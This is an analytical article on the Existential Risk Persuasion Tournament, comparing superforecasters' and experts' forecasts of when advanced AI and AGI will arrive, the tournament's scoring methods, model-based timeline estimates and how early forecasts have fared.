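# When will AGI arrive? Superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

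## How the tournament worked and what it asked about AI's arrival

In 2022, a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, gave a median date of 2060 for the arrival of advanced AI. The experts who debated them for months gave a median of 2046.

Both dates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how people can predict better, ran from June to October 2022. The tournament mainly asked how likely it was that nuclear war, pandemics, AI or another cause would kill a tenth of humanity, or all of it, within the century, and the dates for AI were something of a side product. FRI's research director, the economist Ezra Karger, described how the tournament began in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think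 about existential risks*. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published a book with a table of his own estimates of such risks, COVID-19 had made the subject feel less remote, and they could find no systematic survey of what a large group of people thought. The team then spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

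### Superforecasters and experts

The term "superforecaster" comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded in the 2010s. Entrants gave probabilities for events, and the organisers graded them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If an event happened, a forecast of 80% scored 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scored 0.49. People who kept their scores low over many questions were called superforecasters.

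Those questions mostly concerned geopolitics and economics and were resolved within about two years, so the superforecaster title is good evidence of skill at that kind of forecasting. In the post *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar and FRI concede that there is limited evidence that this skill carries over to technical subjects such as AI, or to forecasts decades ahead.

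Some of the experts were volunteers. Phil Tetlock's research team posted an open sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which used the XPT's working title. It asked anyone interested to leave an email address and promised a longer survey later. Two analysts then classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third rater settled disagreements, according to the tournament report as quoted by a reader under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

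The tournament had 169 participants, but FRI's publications differ on the split. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while FRI's project page and its 2025 articles give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The second version is very probably right, because 78 superforecasters answered an unpaid survey after the tournament, which is a plausible turnout from 89 people but a very surprising one from 80. This matters little for the AI dates, since at most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answered the main question about them.

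The makeup of the expert group matters more. About 42% of the experts said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism (EA) movement, against 9% of the superforecasters. EA members try to work out how to do the most good, and many have long counted AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Much of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI under control, grew up in and around the movement. Critics worry about selection, because someone who already thinks powerful AI is close has more reason to work on it, go to such meetups, and give several months to a tournament about human extinction. The expert median might then reflect who signed up more than what AI specialists in general believe.

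The 42% covers experts of every kind, including those on nuclear weapons and biology, so it doesn't give the share among AI specialists, and attending a meetup is a weak sign of belief. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were probably more open than their colleagues to unorthodox ideas. This is a guess, since participants took no personality test. The broader concern that the participants were unrepresentative has more support, because only nine AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI, and the report's own appendix warns against treating the volunteers as representative of their fields.

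### Four rounds of forecasting

In the first stage, each participant forecast alone and in private. In the second, superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. FRI then combined these into mixed teams for the third stage, when the two groups made most of their attempts to persuade each other. In the fourth, each mixed team saw another team's forecasts and arguments and could revise its own forecasts one last time. Forecasts closed on 31 October.

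Teams also wrote up the main arguments behind their forecasts, and FRI gave prizes for good rationales. The hope was that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring judgement, and the two groups would converge. They did not converge, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

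The tournament's format may partly explain the lack of agreement. Participants argued in writing on an online platform. One of them, commenting on the announcement, remembered spending about ninety minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh. Teammates were a dozen people, most of them anonymous. Another participant kept wishing for a chat server and some calls. Karger acknowledged in the interview that FRI hadn't required any time on video or steered people towards the points where they disagreed. The lack of agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that better argument couldn't have produced agreement.

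### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

A forecast about 2060 can't be given a Brier score until 2060. To get around this, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* to split good forecasters into two separate teams, ask each person to predict the other team's median answer, and pay more for closer predictions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a design paper from the March before the tournament, planned to ask people for both their own forecast and a prediction of everyone else's on each long-run question. The XPT then paid bonuses to participants who predicted others' answers well and wrote persuasive rationales.

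Suppose five people on the other team expect advanced AI in 2035, 2045, 2060, 2070 and 2100, so their median is 2060. Mira predicts that the median will be 2055, which is five years off, so her squared error is 25. Tom predicts 2040, which is twenty years off, so his squared error is 400. Mira gets the bigger prize within days.

A small game in the 2021 paper shows why this would make forecasters think about AI rather than guess what is popular. Three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have all settled on one of these numbers, even a lazy one, none of them gains by changing it. But if they all know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, the others can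 win only by matching her, which leaves 500 million as the only stable answer.

The researchers also tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021, who forecast things like COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices for the end of that month. One group could win money for accuracy, one for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. This is a decent result for reciprocal scoring, but the forecasts covered less than four weeks, so it is little evidence of how well the method works over four decades.

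Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting opinion, which may be wrong. If advanced AI arrives in 2038 in the example above, Tom's forecast was closer to the truth, but Mira still has the money. The design paper describes this limitation openly, calling the method a "silver standard" that can provide only "intersubjective truth."

The mathematics in the 2021 paper shows where the trouble gets in. Take a forecaster who cares about being right and also wants the prize, and who has only one number to submit. Her best choice is a weighted average:

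f = (α × T + π × M) / (α + π)

T is the forecaster's own estimate of the truth, M is what she expects the others to say on average, α is how much she cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. If she believes 2040, expects the others to say 2060 and weighs the two equally, she submits 2050. In the paper's model, this pull towards the others' answers does no harm, because everyone's information is centred on the true answer and she has no reason to expect the others to differ from her. That assumption fails if a whole field is too hopeful or too gloomy. The design paper proposed asking separately for her own forecast and her prediction of the others' forecasts. This reduces the pull, but the prize then provides no direct check on her own forecast.

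Private knowledge is a related problem, and possibly a bigger one for AI. A forecaster who has read something that the other team hasn't will do better to ignore it. The paper's remedy is large teams. If each of fifty opponents has a 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all fifty miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. This works for an article, but if a researcher has seen unpublished results inside a laboratory, each opponent's chance of finding them could easily be zero.

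FRI found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower odds of catastrophe. But someone whose own view is near the middle can predict the typical answer by consulting that view, and would score well whether or not the typical answer was right, so the finding doesn't show that the lower odds are more accurate.

### The advanced AI question

The date of 2060 answers question 44. It asked when the first "unified AI system" to meet four criteria would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". Forecasters gave a median year, plus an early and a late year to bracket it. The system must:

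1. reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which the judges are trying to catch the machine out;
2. answer questions with high competency across diverse fields of expertise;
3. show high competency on the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming tasks (the level is roughly that of a job interview for programmers);
4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play or less.

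The game was a famously hard problem for AI researchers, though it looks out of place here. A player has to make long sequences of moves before scoring any points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets very little feedback.

The public forecasting site Metaculus has an AGI question that shares criteria with this one and sets numerical thresholds for "high competency". An AI must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and solve 90% of the interview-level APPS problems on the first attempt.

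One system has to meet all four criteria because the question is about general ability. By 2022 programs could already beat people at many single tasks, and a separate chatbot, coding tool and game player would be little evidence that anyone had built a system with broad ability. Requiring all four in one system makes the expected date later. Suppose a forecaster gives each criterion an 80% chance of being within reach by some year. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them would be 0.8 to the power of 4, about 41%. In practice progress on one tends to come with progress on the others, so the right figure is somewhere between 41% and 80%. Hadshar quotes a team that thought the question-answering and programming criteria were likely to be met sooner, but that getting all four together was much harder.

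The word "tested" could also push forecasts later. Another team doubted that anybody would set out to build a system with exactly these four abilities. The abilities might arrive only as by-products of a much stronger system, whose makers might not bother to test it on a 1980s video game. Researchers could also move on to a different game. A forecaster who took these objections seriously would give a later date than the one on which they expected the abilities to exist, but the published medians don't show how many forecasters did so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a review of the first XPT questions to resolve, lists the date of advanced AI among the items to look at again in 2030.

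### The Bostrom question

Question 51 asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100, with no checklist of criteria. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

Using Nick Bostrom's judgment as the test has some merit. A checklist written in 2022 can become outdated, since a system might pass every test on it but be very bad at ordinary office work, or do the office work without ever being tested. A well-informed person can judge whatever exists in 2030 as a whole, and nobody can train a model to his judgment as they could to a fixed benchmark.

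Because Nick Bostrom's judgment would settle the question, forecasters had to predict his standards as well as the technology. One team listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" as a separate possible obstacle, alongside slow science and global catastrophe. Bostrom could withhold his agreement for years after most specialists accepted that AGI existed, or announce it while they still doubted it. He was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, yet the median superforecaster gave about a 75% chance of AGI by then. Most forecasters must therefore have read the question as asking whether AGI would meet Bostrom's standards, even if someone else applied them.

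### Two more definitions, after the tournament

FRI asked participants further questions in a postmortem survey between November 2022 and February 2023. This time they earned no reward for accuracy and did not discuss the questions with teammates. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so some participants may have answered before seeing it and others after.

The survey asked for the probability of AGI by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that are "fully substitutable for human labor" or that power a comparably profound transformation. A machine that could do every job at ten times a human's wage would be too expensive to meet the first half of the definition.

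The tournament also asked about transformative AI (TAI), a term people generally use for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It defined TAI's arrival in purely economic terms, as a year in which the world's real output is more than 15% above the highest output in any earlier full year. Normal growth is around 3%. Because the comparison is with the best earlier year, a rebound from a slump counts only if output rises more than 15% above the old peak. The definition doesn't require AI to be the cause, so a boom with some other cause would qualify. An AI that could do everything would not meet the definition if laws or a shortage of factories kept it out of most of the economy.

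These are much harder to meet than the four tests in question 44, and the forecasts reflected this. The superforecasters who took the survey had forecast advanced AI for 2060, but their median estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%.

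## What each group forecast, and how firm the numbers are

When forecasts closed in October 2022, superforecasters and experts differed by 14 years on when advanced AI would arrive, and by 25 percentage points on the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The table shows the median answers that Hadshar reports. The "all experts" column includes the AI domain experts, whom FRI recruited as specialists in AI, and specialists in nuclear war, biology and existential risk.

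| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI: median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI: 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| *People answering* | *32–34* | *23–24* | *9* |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| *People answering* | *27–32* | *12–15* | *5* |

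The 90% ranges show how unsure a typical forecaster was, not how much forecasters differed from each other. A typical superforecaster saw a 5% chance of advanced AI by 2035, and a 5% chance that it would come after 2120 or never. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives 2048 as the superforecasters' median date for a 25% chance. The review equates the XPT's definition with Metaculus's, but the XPT question had only some of the Metaculus criteria. So superforecasters saw nearly a one in four chance of advanced AI by 2046, the experts' median, and the superforecasters' median of 2060 is well inside the experts' range.

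### A rough date for the Bostrom question

FRI published no median year for the Bostrom question, but simple arithmetic on its figures gives a rough one. Suppose each group's probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' line then reaches 50% at

2050 + 50 × (50 − 20.5) / (74.8 − 20.5) ≈ 2077

and the AI domain experts' line reaches it at

2050 + 50 × (50 − 46) / (87 − 46) ≈ 2055.

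That is a gap of about 22 years, compared with 14 on the advanced AI question. The gap is wider because the superforecasters' rough date for Bostrom's agreement is 17 years after their date for advanced AI, while the AI domain experts' is only 9 years after.

The straight line is a better guess for the superforecasters than for the AI domain experts. The superforecasters' probability rises by about one point a year both before and after 2050, while the experts' probability rises by nearly two points a year until 2050 and by less than one afterwards. If that slowdown is gradual, the experts' probability would reach 50% nearer 2052 or 2053, and the gap between the two groups would be closer to 25 years.

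### What a median of five people is worth

Only five AI domain experts answered the Bostrom question, so their median of 46% for 2050 is one person's forecast, the third of the five when ranked.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the five had said 10%, 20%, 46%, 80% and 95%. The median would have fallen from 46% to 33% if the person who said 95% had dropped out, or risen to 63% if the person who said 10% had. About half of the experts did leave the tournament early, so dropouts could easily have shifted the median like this.

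Even with a random sample of five experts, we would learn little about the field. Each expert's answer has a 50% chance of being above the field's median, so the chance that all five are on the same side of it is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%. We could be 94% confident only that the median was between the lowest and highest of the five answers. With nine experts, we could be about 96% confident that it was between the second-lowest and second-highest. The XPT's experts were volunteers rather than a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

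The two expert columns agree closely partly because they include some of the same people. The AI domain experts are part of "all experts" and make up at least a third of the people who answered each question, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would be between two separate groups.

### The same questions, asked another way

The postmortem survey is a useful check because many more people answered it, though alone and without pay. The table gives the median probabilities, with the number of respondents in brackets.

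| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 13% (78) | 25% (59) | 20% (23) |
| TAI by 2070 (survey) | 3.8% (78) | 16% (58) | 15% (23) |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 (survey) | 3% (78) | 10% (58) | 5% (23) |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 (tournament) | 2.75% (34) | 16.9% (10) | 25% (5) |

FRI asked about growth above 15% in a year in both the survey and the tournament. The tournament figures in the last row cover only participants who also took the survey. Among all experts in the tournament, the median was 19%.

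Five AI domain experts gave a median of 25% in the tournament, but 23 such experts gave a median of 5% in the survey. The survey's lack of pay and discussion might explain some of this drop, but the superforecasters' median barely changed under the same conditions. More likely, the five did not represent the other AI specialists in the tournament. Their figures for the Bostrom question are doubtful for the same reason. The 2046 date for advanced AI is somewhat more reliable, since it comes from nine AI domain experts and the wider group of 23 or 24 gave the same median.

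The superforecasters' lower odds are much more robust. They gave a lower probability than either expert group on every row of the table, as they had on the Bostrom question. The size of the gap depends heavily on what FRI asked. On the straight-line arithmetic above, superforecasters put the chance of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2070 at about 42%, and AI domain experts put it at about 62%. When FRI asked in the survey about AI cheap enough to substitute fully for human labour, the figures for 2070 were 13% and 20%. Changing the definition lowered the superforecasters' answer by about 29 percentage points, which is more than the largest gap between the two groups.

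Some of that drop is reasonable. Bostrom could affirm that AGI exists while it is still too expensive to replace most workers. The samples also differ. Fewer than half of the 78 superforecasters in the survey had answered the Bostrom question, and those who chose to may have been more interested in AI.

Other answers are harder to defend because all three groups gave the same event a lower probability by 2100 than by 2070. The survey defined TAI as growth above 15%, so the second and third rows of the table differ only in their deadlines. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 should be at least as high. The drop was small for superforecasters, from 3.8% to 3%, but larger for AI domain experts, from 15% to 5%.

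Taking medians can't by itself explain this. If every person had given at least as high a probability for 2100 as for 2070, the group's median for 2100 could not have been lower. So if the same people answered both questions, as the matching numbers suggest, at least one person in each group contradicted themselves, though the medians don't show how many did. One possible explanation is that a question about "transformative AI" makes people think about AI, while a question about world output makes them think about past economic growth, in which 15% in a year looks outlandish.

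Hadshar points out a similar mismatch. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years, by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Two extra years can't plausibly explain differences that large. Perhaps people had a looser idea of AGI in mind when they agreed with the statement than when they gave a number for a strict definition.

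### Putting the forecasts into Cotra's model

FRI also tried to estimate the arrival date indirectly. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a model that estimates when developers could afford enough computation to train transformative AI. The XPT had asked about several of the model's inputs, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes what happened when FRI replaced Cotra's numbers with the forecasters'.

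The model starts with how much computation the training would take using 2020 methods. Nobody knows, so Cotra used a wide range of estimates based on comparisons with biology. These "biological anchors" include the computation done by a human brain over a lifetime and by the whole of evolution.

The next part is how much computation a developer could pay for in a given year:

affordable computation = dollars spent on training × operations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

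All three terms grow over time. The model's probability for a given year is the share of Cotra's range that affordable computation covers by then. With her own inputs, that share was about 46% for 2050.

FRI kept the range of requirements, because the XPT had no questions about it, and replaced the three terms in the formula. It took the superforecasters' median forecasts of the price of computing power and the cost of the largest AI experiment in 2024 and 2050, and calculated the steady rate of change that would connect each pair. It did the same for algorithms, using forecasts for 2024 and 2030 of how efficiently a program could learn to classify images.

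| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar at the start | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

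Spending growth made the most difference. If the largest training run costs $35 million in 2024 and the cost doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches about $130 million in 2040 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra thought a developer would be willing to spend about $100 billion on computation for a transformative model by 2040, more than 700 times the $130 million.

The price of computation also mattered a good deal. Over 25 years, computation becomes about 1,000 times cheaper if its price halves every 2.5 years, and about 70 times cheaper if it halves every 4.1 years. The starting prices aren't quite comparable, since the XPT question was about retail prices and Cotra assumed that big companies pay two to three times less.

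Superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra only about algorithms, and that comparison is weak. Progress is probably faster on a narrow task with a fixed test than towards AI that can transform the economy, and Cotra had adjusted for this. FRI made a similar adjustment to the superforecasters' figure, lengthening it from 1.6 years to 2.7, and the results hardly changed.

With the superforecasters' median inputs, the model gives a chance of about 3% that developers can afford the necessary computation by 2030, 20% by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. With Cotra's inputs, the chance is 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. FRI also ran the model with the fastest and slowest progress in the superforecasters' 90% ranges, which gave chances of 32% and 7% by 2050. The experts' forecasts gave similar results, except that their fastest progress gave a chance of about 51% by 2050.

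FRI gives the implied median date as about 2080 in its post on timelines and about 2090 in its post on biological anchors, and doesn't explain the difference. A straight line from 35% in 2070 to 60% in 2100 crosses 50% in 2088, so 2090 fits the published probabilities better. Both dates are decades later than Cotra's own overall median, which she put at 2050 in 2020 and revised to 2040 in August 2022.

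The result also depends heavily on the part of the model that FRI didn't change. If transformative AI needs far less computation than Cotra supposed, the slow growth in spending that the superforecasters predicted is compatible with a very early date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later blog post, defends the model's basic approach because AI's improvement since 2020 has come from more computation. But this supports the formula more than it supports any particular inputs.

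### The same forecasts in Epoch's model

In May 2023 the research group Epoch released a similar model called the Direct Approach. It estimates how much computation transformative AI needs using scaling laws rather than biology. Scaling laws are regular patterns in how AI models improve as developers train them with more computation. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, ran this model with superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of spending and algorithms.

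Epoch's default inputs extended past trends, with spending on the largest training run growing by 34% to 91% a year. Superforecasters' forecasts implied growth of 6% to 11%, and experts' implied 6% to 20%. Epoch assumed algorithms would become roughly 1.6 to 4.5 times as efficient each year, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 times for superforecasters and 1.4 to 1.7 times for experts. Even the experts, whose dates for advanced AI were much earlier than the superforecasters', expected growth in spending to slow sharply.

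Epoch, which could use research published after the XPT closed, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in August 2022. If that is right, spending had already passed the superforecasters' $35 million forecast for 2024 before they finished forecasting. The starting figure has little effect on the model's dates, though. The growth rate of spending matters most, as it does in Cotra's model.

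The median arrival year for TAI was 2036 with Epoch's own inputs, 2052 with experts' inputs, and 2065 with superforecasters' inputs. Each figure is an average of five runs, because the model's random sampling makes its output vary slightly from run to run.

Using superforecasters' views on spending and algorithms as inputs, Epoch's model gives a median arrival date of 2065 for transformative AI (TAI), and Cotra's gives 2080 or 2090. The probability of TAI by 2070 is 53% in Epoch's model and 35% in Cotra's. When FRI asked superforecasters for that probability directly, their median was 3.8%.

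The model outputs are not a reliable guide to what the forecasters believed, because FRI never asked them how much computation transformative AI would need, and Hadshar judges from their comments during the tournament that they probably wouldn't have accepted Cotra's assumptions. For example, a forecaster who thinks AI needs a conceptual breakthrough can expect computation to become very cheap and still expect no transformative AI.

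Combining separate medians is also a problem. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2040 will probably also expect companies to spend enormous sums on it, but the model leaves out that connection when it uses the group's median spending forecast by itself.

The percentages also don't describe quite the same event. Cotra's model estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI. A superforecaster could think the training will be affordable by 2070 but still doubt that the world economy would grow fast enough to meet the survey's definition.

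## The reasons forecasters gave, and how they have held up

Each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments, and Hadshar sorted these summaries into reasons for early and late dates. Superforecasters and experts shared teams for much of the tournament, and the summaries rarely name anyone, so nobody can reliably tell which group an argument came from.

Forecasts on the Bostrom question varied widely. One argument came with forecasts of 55% for 2030 and 100% for both 2050 and 2100. Another came with forecasts of close to 0% for 2030, 15–40% for 2050 and about 70% for 2100. The 100% forecasts don't quite fit the accompanying rationale, which included the possibility that a catastrophe might set humanity back by decades.

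### Recent progress and the need for breakthroughs

Forecasters who gave early dates pointed to how fast language models were improving. One team looked at the steps from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3 and the rumoured GPT-4, and thought that at that rate a machine might pass the Turing test within a decade. Another noted that machine learning had been reaching milestones sooner than people expected, and thought a single system might meet all four criteria for advanced AI by the late 2020s or early 2030s.

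Other forecasters replied that a few good years are a short baseline. The idea of AI was about 75 years old, and many optimistic predictions had failed in that time. One team thought its members disagreed mainly because some extrapolated the very recent trend and others took this longer view.

One reason the optimists trusted the trend was the scaling hypothesis, which holds that larger models with more data and computation will be enough to reach AGI without new theory. Some forecasters disagreed. One described current research as a dead end, and another expected AGI to need at least one paradigm shift and probably a few.

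A subtler objection was that growth which will soon level off can look exactly like growth which won't. On an S-shaped curve, capability in year t is

L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, m is the year of fastest growth and k sets the speed. Long before year m, this is almost exactly L × e^(−km) × e^(kt), which is ordinary exponential growth. Early data reveal only the product L × e^(−km), so a forecaster can't work out the ceiling and the midpoint separately. If capability doubles every year, a curve whose midpoint comes ten years later and whose ceiling is about 1,000 times higher has the same early history.

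Uncertainty about when progress will slow is reasonable on this argument, but it is only weak evidence that AGI will arrive late, because the ceiling could just as well be far above human ability.

So far the trend has continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisits his March 2025 claim that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining (learning from huge amounts of text), reinforcement learning (practice with rewards), more computation while a model answers, and software that lets models work as agents. All four were still working in October 2026. In 2022, most people used "scaling" to mean only pretraining, so forecasters who doubted that bigger models alone would be enough may have been partly right. The "dead end" claim has held up much less well, since all four are ways of getting more out of deep learning.

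### Generality and the last few percent

Some forecasters expected that combining many abilities in one model would take more data and computing power than current trends would provide. One team cited Gato in response, a 2022 DeepMind model that used a single network for tasks as different as chatting, playing Atari games and moving a robot arm. Gato showed that one network could do many kinds of task, but not that it could do each as well as the advanced AI question required.

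The debate about generality continues in 2026, but it is now about whether models can do messy work. Rob Wiblin, in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Clean work is, roughly, work with a clear goal and a checkable answer. Toby Ord, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away and warns against trusting how impressive models look on the surface. The argument that models lack generality has probably held up best of all the arguments for late dates.

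Forecasters also worried that the last part of the problem would be the hardest. One team cited driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem seemed to take about 10% of the work. If that applied to AGI, and the first 90% took five years of steady effort, the rest would take another 45.

But effort on AI hasn't been steady. If it doubled every year, five years of work would add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units, and the whole problem would need ten times that, or 310. Developers would reach that total after about 8.3 years, so the last 10% would take a little over three years rather than 45.

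AI covered the last stretch quickly on at least one hard test, FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult maths problems. AI's best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and Todd gives 94% for September 2026. But FrontierMath's problems are very clearly defined, and driverless cars show that the real world can be harder than a test.

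### Data, money and outside events

One team argued that most problems have no training data, because nobody has digitised most of what people do. Reinforcement learning has weakened this objection, because a model can produce its own training data by trying a problem many times while a program checks its answers. This works best where a program can do the checking, as in maths and coding, so the objection still partly holds for work such as management or nursing.

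Another argument was that developers would run out of money. One team cited a calculation that, if the spending trend continued from 2018, a single experiment would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could pay. That trend was indeed far too steep to last, but spending could slow a great deal and still grow much faster than the superforecasters expected. Developers also have far more income now. Todd puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026.

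Forecasters also listed events outside the field that might delay AI, including recessions, regulation and attacks on AI systems by hostile states or protesters. One team noted that a war could halt progress but could also start an arms race. Another relayed an argument it credited to Nick Bostrom, that we may live in a simulation whose controllers don't want us to build AGI.

Such events affect the late end of a forecast much more than the middle. Someone who sees a 10% chance that a catastrophe will permanently prevent advanced AI should move their median only to the year by which they would otherwise have given it a 56% chance of arriving, since 0.9 × 56% is about 50%. The late end can move to "never". One team said its late-end forecasts were "never" because some members put the chance of human extinction by distant dates above 5%.

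### Whose forecasts to trust

Some forecasters deferred to people who had spent longer on the subject. One team cited Ajeya Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the users of Metaculus, all of whom gave earlier dates than most superforecasters. Another argument was based on an estimate by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060. Karnofsky's estimate drew partly on Cotra's model, so a forecaster who treated the two as independent would count Cotra's work twice.

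Other teams replied that people have been predicting AI too early for decades. They mentioned Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 and a claim that Metaculus is too optimistic about technology.

The evidence for a general bias towards optimism is mixed. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computation and research output. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted 32 milestones, and concludes that they got the overall pace about right. The sceptical teams may have given too much weight to bold predictions by famous people, which are easier to remember than cautious survey answers.

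### Months of debate

The two groups did not move towards each other, although they should have if these arguments had persuaded people. The superforecasters' forecasts moved closer together, while the AI domain experts' forecasts moved further apart. Hadshar measures this with the standard deviation, which is larger when forecasts are more spread out.

| Change in spread during the tournament | Superforecasters | AI domain experts |
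|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | −38% | +35% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | −42% | +207% |

The 207% figure means the spread roughly tripled, but only five AI domain experts answered that question, so one person could have caused the increase. For example, if their forecasts had started at 40%, 44%, 46%, 50% and 55%, and only the highest had changed, to 84%, the standard deviation would have tripled and the median would have stayed at 46%.

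The superforecasters' figures are more solid because about 30 superforecasters answered each question, but they don't show that the group was getting closer to the truth. People who talk mostly to each other, and are paid partly for predicting each other's answers, may well agree on something false.

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with much more conversation, including video calls, which the XPT had lacked. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes how eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks debating eleven experts who were worried about AI. They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median probability went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Each side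 could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

Different expectations about human-level AI don't explain much of the disagreement about risk either. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the worried group gave 88%. Near-term progress in many AI capabilities also mattered little to either side's view of the risk.

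The two groups disagreed more about the timing of what would come after AGI. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. People who agree on when AGI will arrive can therefore still differ by four centuries on when AI will displace humans.

### The first questions to resolve

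By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) knew the outcomes of 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from September 2025, gives the probabilities that forecasters had assigned to those outcomes. Four of the 38 concerned AI benchmarks.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
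| Score on MMLU (exam in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts on every row of the table. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025 at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

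One way to measure how much this should raise our trust in the experts is to divide their probability for each outcome by the superforecasters', which gives about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. The four outcomes are clearly not independent, since better language models raised all the scores together. If there was only one surprise, the results were closer to three times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent. A ratio near three is still decent evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but it is not nearly enough to show that 2046 is a better date than 2060.

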